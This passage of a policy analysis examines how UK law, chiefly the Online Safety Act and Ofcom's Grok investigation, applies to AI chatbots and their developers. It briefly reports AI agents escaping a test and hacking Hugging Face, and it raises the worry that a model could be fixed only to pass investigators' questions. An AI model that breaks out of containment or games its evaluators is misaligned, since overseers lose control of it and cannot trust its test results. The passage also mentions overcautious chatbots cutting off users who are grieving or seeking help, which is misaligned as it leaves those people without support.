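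Ofcom's enforcement supports two of the other classifications. Katten reports that Ofcom has fined a nudification site for lacking robust age checks, and in January 2026 began investigating Novi, the company behind the generative AI service Joi.com. The investigation concerns a children's access assessment and child safety, which are duties of user-to-user services, so Ofcom evidently thought Joi.com might be one.

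Under the Act, the provider of a user-to-user service is generally whoever controls who can use it, and the provider of a search service is generally whoever controls the search engine. If a companion app runs on another company's model, the app's owner decides who can join and which characters they can share. The model's developer can therefore supply many regulated apps through a programming interface without becoming the provider of any of them. It does become a provider if it runs its own chatbot with live search, but the duties then apply to that chatbot and not to other uses of the model.

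### Where lawyers read the Act differently

Before Ofcom published its explainer, the authorities had difficulty giving a consistent answer. In November 2025 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covers generative AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. Later that month a member of the House of Lords asked how the Act applied to conversations in which a chatbot had not searched online. Baroness Lloyd replied that the Act covers chatbots with sharing or live search, which did not directly answer the question. She added that the department was looking for gaps.

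The main disagreements now concern which outputs count as user-generated content. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom wrote that anything a character produces is user-generated content if a user has made that character available to others. Rei-Anderson finds this questionable, because content qualifies only if another user can encounter it, and nobody else can see a private chat between a person and a character.

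Ofcom can argue that the character's creator is one user, who has applied an automated tool, and that the person chatting with the character is another, who encounters the result. This argument is persuasive for the character's name, picture and opening message, which the creator may have written, but less so for later replies in a long conversation, which depend more on the developer's model and on what the second user has typed.

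Search raises a similar problem. A chatbot might answer a child's question about dieting with a sensible health page, but add its own encouragement to stop eating. On Rei-Anderson's reading, the search duties cover the page but not what the model added. Winston Taylor points out that the Act defines search results as content presented "by operation of the search engine", and does not limit them to copies of other people's material. On that reading, the duties could also cover the harmful addition.

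Rei-Anderson also doubts whether search results count if the chatbot itself decided to search, since the Act refers to a request "made by the user". But Part 3 of the Act defines searching broadly, as search by any means, including text, images and speech. A person who asks for today's train times has probably made a search request, even without asking the chatbot to look online. Someone who asks for a poem probably has not, even if the chatbot looks up a fact for it.

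He also objects more broadly that the duties fit chatbots badly even when they apply. A platform's risk assessment has to consider how easily, quickly and widely users might spread content, but a chatbot's private answer may never spread. Removing a post protects everyone who has not seen it yet, but by the time anyone reports a chatbot's answer, its only reader has already read it. Useful protection would have to come earlier, from testing the chatbot and limiting what it says. Ofcom could expect some of this under the risk assessment duties, but only for outputs the Act covers.

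### How many people use these chatbots

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026, and published the results on 24 November as *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17 only, and 64% for adults. It also reports that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day.

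Of the child users, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% used them for company or to have someone to talk to. If the 81% applies to the whole age range, about 7% of online children use chatbots for company. The United Kingdom has roughly eight million people aged 8 to 17, so this would be around half a million children. The figures are based on children's own reports, and the survey did not establish whether chatbots had harmed them.

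The 81% figure covers chatbots whether or not the Act regulates them. A child would find the legal differences hard to notice. A pupil might ask for help with a history essay and get an answer drawn from live websites, a function Ofcom treats as search. If she then asks why her friend has stopped speaking to her, the chatbot may answer without searching. The search duties probably cover the first answer but not the second, although both appear in the same conversation.

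Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions, on the same day as the survey. According to a summary by Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, because a chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. A child could gradually come to rely on a chatbot instead of her friends without receiving any message that the Act would classify as illegal or harmful. Researchers do not yet know how often this happens or what its effects are.

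## Investigating X over Grok, and the plan to cover standalone chatbots

In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating the social network X after people used its Grok account to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The investigation could cover what appeared on X, but Ofcom could not investigate xAI, the company that trains Grok, over illegal images that people made in Grok's own app. Ministers then gained the power to extend the Online Safety Act to standalone chatbots, and in December they began consulting on how to use it.

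### How an Ofcom investigation works

Ofcom judges a company's systems, so its investigators mostly want documents such as risk assessments and moderation records. A case can go through these stages:

1. Ofcom gathers evidence. It can send an information notice under section 100 of the Act, and the company must answer accurately, completely and on time.
2. If Ofcom thinks the company has broken a duty, it issues a provisional decision that sets out its reasons and evidence.
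3. The company makes representations, in which it can dispute the facts, the law and any proposed penalty.
4. Ofcom makes a final decision, which the Act calls a confirmation decision. It can order the company to take particular steps to comply or to remedy the harm, and it can impose a fine.
5. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

Ignoring an information notice is a breach in itself. In September 2025 Ofcom sent one to XGroovy, a pornography site it was already investigating over age checks. The company did not reply, so in November Ofcom widened the investigation to cover that failure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications expanded investigation into XGroovy's compliance*. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a notice (Ofcom, 2026). The Act also makes it a crime to ignore a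 notice or knowingly give false answers. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager, who may then face prosecution as well.

Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, individuals can now be criminally liable for failing to comply with a confirmation decision about intimate images, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it in the United Kingdom, but only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people there. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

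These orders also have awkward limits, as Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom can apply for one only while the breach continues, so a site that blocks British users just before the hearing can avoid an order, even if it could easily reopen later. Ofcom also cannot get an order solely because a company has not paid its fine. Interim orders exist for urgent cases, but Ofcom needs almost as much evidence for one as for a full order.

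Griffiths suggested changing all three rules. He also suggested that the committee consider giving Ofcom a new power to order a company to act in urgent cases, because any court process is slow.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying worldwide revenue is broadly what a company earns worldwide from the services that the Act regulates. The 10% limit applies to companies with more than £180 million of this revenue.

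Suppose a companion app has qualifying revenue of £40 million a year. Ten per cent of that is £4 million, so the higher £18 million limit applies, and Ofcom could in theory fine it 45% of a year's revenue. A hypothetical social network with qualifying revenue of £2 billion could be fined up to £200 million. Without the percentage rule, it could lose no more than 0.9% of its revenue, which its managers might treat as a business cost.

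Actual fines have been much smaller. By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling just over £7 million, or about £230,000 per fine on average. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed. Most of the early cases involved small companies based abroad. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, but Ofcom has not yet tested this with a large fine on a major platform.

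### The Grok case from January to February

xAI offers Grok as a standalone chatbot. X has also built a version into its social network, where people can ask the Grok account to alter a photograph and then share the result.

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026 and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting users in the United Kingdom. X met the deadline, and xAI replied on the same day. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had:

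- assessed the risk of people seeing illegal content, and updated that assessment before making significant changes to the service
- taken appropriate steps to stop people seeing the most serious illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and sexual abuse images of children
- removed illegal content quickly once it knew about it
- had regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law
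- assessed the risks to children, and updated that assessment before significant changes
- used highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography

The duty to update the risk assessment may be the easiest to check. X should have a dated document showing that, before it introduced Grok's image tools, it considered how people might misuse them. Deciding whether X removed images quickly enough, or did enough to prevent them, requires more judgement.

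On 15 January Ofcom reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation, and the following week sent X legally binding information requests. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

In its statement of 3 February, Ofcom explained why it was not also investigating xAI. It said the Act did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, because the Act's duties on illegal content cover only what users share with each other or find through search. Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks and considering a narrower investigation into age checks for pornography.

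The result is hard to defend as policy. Suppose a man asks the Grok account on X to undress a colleague in a photograph, and the picture appears in a public thread. X has duties to assess and reduce that risk, but xAI has no such duties if he makes the same picture in the standalone app. He may be committing a crime in both cases, since creating or requesting such an image became unlawful on 6 February 2026. The police can pursue him, but Ofcom can't require the app to refuse his request.

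The ICO opened its own investigation on 3 February into whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images.

### Where the case stands now

As of 14 October 2026, Ofcom was deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. Ofcom had earlier found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. The company then changed its systems to block this material for under-18s and unverified users. Ofcom decided to keep monitoring the age checks. It narrowed the rest of the investigation to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert.

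Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the case as open when it was last updated on 14 October. Ofcom has not announced a provisional decision or a fine.

X says it changed Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, while the legal process had produced no decision nine months later. Early pressure from regulators and the public probably did more for potential victims than a fine in 2027 would. But The News International, citing Reuters, reports that Grok was still making sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented. A company's announcement that it has fixed a model is therefore a poor substitute for a formal decision based on evidence.

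If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps. X is better placed to comply than most companies that deploy a model, because it belongs to the same corporate group as xAI.

### Ofcom's other AI cases

In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information notice. The case was part of Ofcom's general work on age checks for pornography. The main breach concerned children's access, so the fine did not directly address the harm to women whose photographs customers uploaded.

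Ofcom opened its investigation into Novi over Joi.com in the same month as the X case, and no outcome has been widely reported. Katten saw the two cases as a notable shift in enforcement towards AI platforms. Two cases in a month are limited evidence of that, especially as Ofcom had already investigated more than 90 platforms of all kinds.

The Crime and Policing Act has since criminalised nudification tools, and it requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of being told that the person shown did not consent, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Companies must also stop people uploading the same images again.

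Another new offence covers AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. Such models were not previously illegal in themselves. The offence applies to the model, not just to a service built on it, but would not normally cover a general-purpose model that some people misuse. Police and prosecutors enforce it, so it gives Ofcom no authority over developers.

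### The power to extend the Act

On 16 February 2026, less than two weeks after Ofcom explained why it could not act, the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Ministers tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill on 2 March. In a letter to an opposition peer, Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The Bill became law on 29 April.

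The amendment added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This section does not itself regulate any chatbot, but it lets a minister do so through regulations. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written while the Bill was still before Parliament, explained that the regulations could:

- bring unregulated generative AI services under the Act, with exemptions for some types and thresholds that others must meet before the duties apply
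- give providers duties that match or resemble the Act's existing duties on illegal content, including duties to report child sexual exploitation and abuse
- let Ofcom demand information, enforce the new duties and write guidance or a code of practice
- cover foreign services, using the Act's existing test of a material risk of significant harm to people in the United Kingdom

The last provision would help Ofcom deal with small foreign apps, as it already can with small foreign forums.

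A minister may use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist "priority offences". These are the crimes the Act treats as most serious, such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse. The second purpose is important for AI agents because an agent that opens accounts for a fraudster may do harm without showing anyone illegal content.

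### What ministers are consulting on

The consultation opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. The government plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Ministers have already decided they want to close the gap and are consulting on how to do it.

Reuters reports in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) that the UK has proposed a new category of AI services under Ofcom's oversight. This could end some of the disputes about whether a chatbot's answer counts as search content. But many chatbots that already fall under the Online Safety Act because they search the internet also write answers without searching. The regulations will need to specify whether the new duties cover those answers too. Otherwise, a standalone chatbot could face stricter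 rules than one with live search.

The proposals cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, as well as chatbots that write text. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also mentions companion chatbots and code generators. It lists the main harms as child sexual abuse material, intimate deepfakes, fraud, terrorist content and material that encourages suicide or self-harm.

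Once these services are fully in scope, providers will have to assess the risk that their services produce illegal content and take steps to reduce it. Ofcom will be able to investigate providers and fine them up to the same maximum as those of other regulated services. The government is still seeking views on which services to cover and exactly what to require of them.

The work would differ between products. The provider of an image generator might block requests to undress people, check uploaded photographs and scan finished pictures before showing them. The provider of a companion app would need to look at whole conversations, because a character might encourage self-harm gradually over several hours. The provider of an agent might limit its actions, for instance by stopping it from sending the same message to thousands of strangers.

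It would be better to base exemptions on what a service can do than on its size alone. A shop's chatbot that only tracks parcels is a good candidate for exemption. Exempting every service with few users would be riskier, because a small nudification app can do serious harm. Griffiths noted that much of Ofcom's early enforcement had focused on smaller services with specific risks.

The government hasn't announced when the new duties will apply. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, but the first duties on illegal content did not come into force until March 2025, partly because Ofcom had to write codes of practice. With a similar delay, Ofcom could not enforce the new rules until 2028.

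### What the extension would leave out

The planned duties concern illegal content and serious crimes, so they would not cover every way a chatbot can hurt someone. This table applies the government's description of the power and the proposals to some likely cases.

| Problem | Would the new duties cover it? |
|---|---|
| A standalone image app makes a fake nude picture of a real person without consent | Yes |
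| A companion chatbot encourages a user to kill herself | Yes |
| An agent sends fraudulent messages on its user's instructions | Probably, because the power covers the use of AI to commit fraud |
| A chatbot recommends a named fund without authorisation | Possibly, if the recommendation breaks financial law |
| A companion chatbot encourages a lonely 14-year-old to spend every evening with it | Not if everything it writes is legal |
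| A chatbot gives a wrong but lawful answer about medicine | No |
| A developer supplies its model to companion apps only through a programming interface | Probably only the apps, because the proposals concern services that people use directly |
| Someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a home computer | Probably not, as there may be no online service to regulate |
| A developer trains a model that is very good at hacking | Not because of the training alone |

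Carrying on unauthorised financial business and breaking the rules on financial promotions are both priority offences under the Online Safety Act. In the case of the named fund, a developer might therefore have to assess the risk of illegal investment advice for Ofcom, even though the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit. Ofcom would have to decide whether the advice was illegal, and the FCA has not published its full reasoning on that question. The two regulators should settle this before the regulations take effect.

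Hacking offences, unlike fraud, are not on the Act's list of priority offences, so the provider of a code generator might have weaker duties to stop it helping someone break into a bank's computers than to stop it helping them write a fraudulent email.

Separate rules for children may cover some of the legal but harmful conversations. The News International reports that the government plans to ban sexual chatbot interactions with minors and require breaks in use for under-18s. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gave ministers further powers over children's online safety. They had promised to act quickly on a consultation on the subject that closed on 26 May, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

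On 9 December, a cross-party group of MPs and peers published an open letter calling for stronger regulation of AI services used by children and more consistent teaching about AI, as reported in PoliticsHome's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026).

### Leaving the scope to ministers

Parliament approved the power before knowing which services it would cover. The government argued that it did not yet have the evidence to write detailed duties into the Bill. Waiting for that evidence might also have meant waiting for another suitable bill. Ministers can amend regulations faster than Parliament can pass a new Act, which matters because AI products change quickly.

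Critics can object to how broad the power is. The amendment, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, lets ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, after the king who could make some laws by proclamation. Companies have to plan without knowing what the rules will require, and a future minister could narrow the rules or exempt an entire type of service.

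The two main safeguards are that the regulations must serve the purposes set out in the Act and that both Houses of Parliament must approve them before they take effect. The second safeguard is limited because MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole. An MP who supports duties for companion apps but thinks the rules for code generators are badly written cannot propose changing only those rules.

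Using regulations seems reasonable for exemptions and technical duties, but it is harder to justify for the basic question of which private conversations the state should regulate. Ministers could partly address this by publishing the draft regulations early, so that Parliament's committees can suggest changes before the final vote.

### Applying platform rules to private conversations

The Act's existing duties on illegal content are poorly suited to private conversations with chatbots, because removing an answer after its only reader has seen it achieves little. A new category would let ministers focus on what providers do beforehand, and they could, for instance, require tests before launch and after each major update. The government has accepted that chatbots work differently from social networks and need more tailored duties.

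Creating sexual images of children is a crime, so a developer that tests whether its model will produce them risks breaking the law. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting approved testers, including AI developers and child protection organisations, run such tests legally.

The regulations could also specify whose state of mind counts when a chatbot produces content such as a threat. One option is to ask whether the same words would be illegal if a person had written them in the same circumstances.

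Privacy is also a concern. DCMS argues that harm from chatbots is hard to spot because they talk to one person in private, often for hours. But people tell chatbots things they would not post on a social network. The Act's exemption for email and text messages suggests that Parliament was cautious about regulating private communication.

A chatbot provider's own software writes half of each conversation, so a duty to control what it writes interferes less with privacy than a duty to read people's messages to each other. But the provider often needs the user's message to judge whether the reply is safe. For example, "Yes, take all of them" may be fatal if the user asked about pills, but not if they asked about biscuits. Providers already process these messages to answer them, but new duties might lead them to keep more conversations, show some to staff and report certain users to the authorities.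 The regulations should limit how long providers can keep this material and who can see it.

Strict duties could also make chatbots too cautious. A company facing a fine of up to 10% of its revenue might set its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide, including one with someone who is grieving or looking for help. The existing duties reduce this risk somewhat, because Ofcom judges whether a company has taken proportionate steps rather than penalising it for each bad answer. Ofcom could ask providers to test how often their chatbots wrongly refuse to help, as well as how often they produce illegal content.

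## Why existing powers often stop short of the model developer

Suppose an American developer updates its frontier model and introduces two faults. The model now generates confident but false claims that people can take money out of a workplace pension at 50. Most people have to wait until 55, rising to 57 in April 2028, and anyone who takes the money early can face tax charges of up to 55%. It also generates fake nude images of real people, including children, when users ask for them.

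A British bank uses the model to answer questions in its app, with image generation turned off. The developer offers the model as a standalone chatbot. A social platform owned by a third company lets users ask the model for text and pictures and share the results. The Treasury has not designated the developer as a critical third party. The FCA, the PRA and Ofcom would all have something to investigate, but only the developer can correct the model.

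### Who could do what about the fault

| Where the fault appears | Demand information | Order a fix | Fine | Stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension answers in the bank's app | FCA and PRA, from the bank (Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 165). PRA, from the developer, if relevant to financial stability (section 165A) | FCA or PRA can make the bank change or withdraw the service (sections 55L and 55M) | The bank (section 206) and responsible managers (section 66) | Only the bank's own use |
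| The same answers, if the Treasury had designated the developer | FCA, PRA and Bank of England, from the developer | They can direct the developer (section 312N) | No power to fine the developer | They can limit or ban its services to financial firms |
| Pension answers in the developer's chatbot | CMA, from the developer, under consumer law | CMA can order the developer to end a breach (Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024) | CMA, up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Nobody |
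| Images on the social platform | Ofcom, from the platform and the developer (Online Safety Act 2023, section 100) | Ofcom can make the platform take steps (section 133) | The platform (section 137) | A court can restrict or block the platform (sections 144 and 146) |
| Images in the developer's chatbot | Ofcom, from the developer, about age checks (section 100) | Ofcom, for age checks only (Part 5) | The developer, for age-check failures only | A court can block the chatbot over serious age-check failures |
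| Images of identifiable people, in either place | ICO, from the developer or the platform (Data Protection Act 2018, section 142) | ICO can order changes (section 149) | ICO, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover (section 155) | ICO can ban unlawful use of personal data |

The chatbot's pension answers are the hardest to deal with. A statement about when people can take their pensions is only information, so the developer needs no authorisation to give it. It is also legal content, so Ofcom has no duty to enforce. The CMA would have to show that the developer misled consumers about its service or fell below the standard of care that consumer law expects, and a few wrong answers might not be enough to show either.

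Regulators can often demand information from a developer even when they cannot tell it what to do. Section 165A covers companies that provide services to authorised firms, and section 100 covers anyone who appears to Ofcom to have information it needs. Ofcom demanded information from xAI in this way, while accepting that it could not investigate the illegal images made in Grok's own app.

Section 144 of the Online Safety Act may go a little further, because it lets a court order companies to stop providing "ancillary" services, including those that help to provide the platform, to a platform that stays in serious breach. Parliament mainly had payments and advertising in mind, but a model that powers the platform's image tool arguably qualifies. If so, a court could order the developer to stop supplying that platform, though the developer could still supply others.

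The ICO has the strongest powers over the developer, because a fake picture of a recognisable person is personal data. If the developer could not run the model without breaking data protection law, an ICO ban could take the model off the British market. But the ICO could do nothing about a false statement about the pension age, because it isn't about any particular person.

### Developers have no general duty before release

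A model developer in Britain does not need approval before releasing a model, unlike a company selling a new medicine, which must first get a licence. The developer in the example could release its update without telling any regulator or testing what the model says about pensions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of controls on how developers train models and use them internally before release.

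In October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in a Cabinet Office announcement, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." No general law requires developers to follow this advice.

Narayan has also argued that existing law is stricter than people think. He told the Labour conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said this was because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this was "overstating the position". Copying unlicensed material to train a model can infringe copyright, but the owners normally have to sue, and the developer can avoid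 the problem by buying licences. Copyright protects the people whose work the developer copied, so a fully licensed model could still give users false answers about pensions.

Developers also have no general duty to report a dangerous failure. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) what reporting rules applied when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In October, the Cabinet Office promised to look at how to identify and report near misses. Some existing duties cover part of this gap, such as the duty to report serious personal data breaches to the ICO, but a model can fail badly without causing such a breach.

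### Regulators have limited rights to look inside

To find out why the update went wrong, an investigator would want the developer's test results, a record of the changes, and access to the old and new versions. The bank would probably have none of these. The PRA could demand them from the developer only if it thought they might matter to the stability of the financial system. It could reasonably argue this if forty banks used the model for payments, but its case would be weak if a single bank used the model to answer questions about pensions.

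Ofcom has better tools for investigating the social platform. It can require the platform to run a test while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. If the tool still produces the illegal images on demand, the platform's claim to have fixed it is wrong. Ofcom would not learn from the test whether the developer knew about the fault before release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified two weaknesses: a lack of statutory access to models and a lack of independent checks on developers' claims about them. The second matters even when a developer cooperates, because a report that a model answered 99% of pension questions correctly is of little use unless someone outside the company can see the questions. The government hopes the new field of AI verification, which develops ways to check such claims, will help. In October the Cabinet Office promised to give details of its support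 for the field in the coming months.

Access to training data would probably help less than access to test results. A frontier model learns from trillions of words, and investigators may not be able to trace a wrong answer to any particular document.

### Most developers are abroad

British law can apply to foreign companies, as the Online Safety Act does, but Parliament has to choose the right activity to regulate. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Breese reports that by the trial Getty accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, so it dropped that part of its claim. For the same reason, a law that regulated only training in Britain would miss most frontier models, but Parliament could avoid this gap by regulating the supply of models to people in Britain.

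A dispute over jurisdiction can take years. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because it found that the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal decided in October 2025 that British data protection law applied to the company's activities.

Fines are also difficult to collect, and most of Ofcom's remain unpaid. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025, and refused to pay the £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed that October. American courts do not generally enforce other countries' fines, so Ofcom has little power over a company with no staff, money or property in Britain.

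These cases are a poor guide to how a large AI developer would behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London and many paying British customers, so defying a UK regulator would be costly for them. They are more likely to comply, or to keep their newest model out of Britain.

Open-weight models are harder to control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release such models, which companies can adopt easily and nobody can recall. If the faulty update in the example were open-weight, a fine might make the developer more careful next time, but it would not correct the copies already running on other people's computers.

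### It can be hard to prove who caused the harm

The bank's wrong pension answers could have causes other than the developer's update. The bank might have given the model an outdated document or a badly written instruction to keep answers short and confident. A software contractor might have removed a check. Mills found that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend more on model providers.

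The bank could test whether the update caused the error by putting the same questions to the old and new versions of the model, with everything else unchanged. If only the new version got the pension age wrong, the update would be the likely cause. This works only if the bank has kept its records and the developer still offers the old version.

The other two products could provide better evidence. If the same error appeared in three unrelated services on the same night, that would strongly suggest the developer was the source. But the FCA sees the bank's records, Ofcom sees the platform's, and neither routinely sees what the developer's own chatbot tells people.

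The rules also give the FCA little reason to find the original cause. The bank is responsible wherever the fault began, so the FCA can close its case without establishing what happened at the developer. The next bank to use the model may then have the same problem.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the companies that use their systems. Those companies often have less power and fewer resources than the developers, and may be badly placed to spot a risk. This concern applies more to a small insurer than to a global bank, which can afford good lawyers and testers.

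### Staff, skills and money

The UK government says it set aside £10 million in 2024 to improve regulators' AI skills. Split equally among the 13 regulators that published plans that year, this would have been about £770,000 each. techUK thought the fund would help with individual projects but noted that it was not a general increase in regulators' budgets.

The shortage was worst outside finance and communications. The medicines regulator had the equivalent of about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device, and expected to have 7.5 a year later. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said it lacked the capacity for its new work. The FCA and Ofcom are better off because both raise most of their money from the companies they regulate and can make a company pay for an outside expert's report.

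Money alone will not give a regulator the skills to judge a frontier model. Few people can design a good test for one, and they can usually earn far more at a developer. A pensions specialist could find the pension fault by asking the right questions, so regulators don't need many of these experts to deal with it. But they would need them to judge whether the developer's fix had worked or had only taught the model to answer the investigators' questions correctly.

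### The duty to support growth

The FCA and the PRA both have an objective to support competitiveness and growth, secondary to their main objectives. Since May 2024, the Deregulation Act 2015 has also required Ofcom to consider economic growth in much of its work. None of these duties prevents a regulator from enforcing the law.

They matter more when a regulator has a choice. If the bank's app is giving customers false information, consumer protection should clearly come first. But the FCA might hesitate to tell every bank to switch off the same model after one complaint, because customers would wait longer for help and the other banks' systems might be working well. Growth could also influence how many staff a regulator assigns to enforcement, or whether it asks ministers for more power.

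Removing the growth duty would not give any of the three regulators a new power over the model developer, so the duty does not explain most of the gap in their powers.

### What regulators can do together

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined in 2021. The Bank of England and the PRA are not members. The forum helps the four regulators share knowledge and give consistent answers. In 2024 the UK government funded a pilot of the forum's AI and Digital Hub, where companies could get informal advice on new products that raised questions for more than one regulator.

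In the first days after the faulty update, the FCA and Ofcom could use the forum to compare the dates of the complaints and notice that they began on the same night. The members could send the developer one set of questions instead of four overlapping ones. They might let the ICO lead on the images, because it has the best powers against the developer, while the FCA dealt with the bank.

Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts what the FCA can do with confidential information from a firm. The FCA can share it with other regulators through certain legal routes, but someone has to check that a route covers the documents and the purpose.

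The forum cannot transfer powers between its members, so if none of the four can make the developer correct its model's answers about pensions, they cannot do so together either. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI across the economy.

Sharing staff would be a practical improvement. techUK proposed that regulators pool experts and computing power so that none would have to build its own team. A small group that could test models for both the FCA and Ofcom would be cheaper than four separate groups, and it might spot a fault that affects both.

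### What the AI Security Institute can do

The institute can test models only by agreement with their developers, because no Act of Parliament gives it powers over them.

This arrangement produces information that the regulators could not easily get themselves. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. The institute can also get the government's attention. On 29 November it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The next day he read part of the letter to MPs, according to Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

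The institute would probably miss the pension fault, because it concentrates on dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It is more likely to find the image fault. If it did so before release, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could release the update anyway.

Voluntary testing may also depend on developers trusting that the testers will not punish them. Constantin reports that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. The fear is reasonable, though the risk depends partly on how the regulator is set up. Parliament could give enforcement powers to a separate body and leave the institute as a research organisation, but developers would still want to know whether the institute's findings would reach the enforcer.

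### Where frontier AI legislation stands

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. The government had not introduced any such legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Ministers are now consulting on powers in the Crime and Policing Act, but these deal mainly with illegal AI-generated content, so they do not fulfil the promise.

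The government has come closest with an amendment it tabled on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Consultation and more detailed regulations would follow.

Smith thinks the power is much broader. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The two descriptions are compatible, because a government can ask for wide powers to achieve a limited aim. Smith also objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. The objection is fair, because the power could affect every major developer.

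The amendment would do little about the faulty update. The Bill concerns the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and the cyber regulations it builds on exclude banking, which has its own rules. Neither a wrong answer about pensions nor a fake picture made at a user's request is a cyber attack.

Ministers have sent mixed signals about going further. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Breese, Narayan said at about the same time that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he wanted to start a new conversation about AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international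 agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home.

As of early December 2026, the United Kingdom has no frontier AI bill before Parliament. On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law to regulate or slow frontier AI. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, which is the main thing such a law might contain.

### Keeping the sector rules and making them clearer

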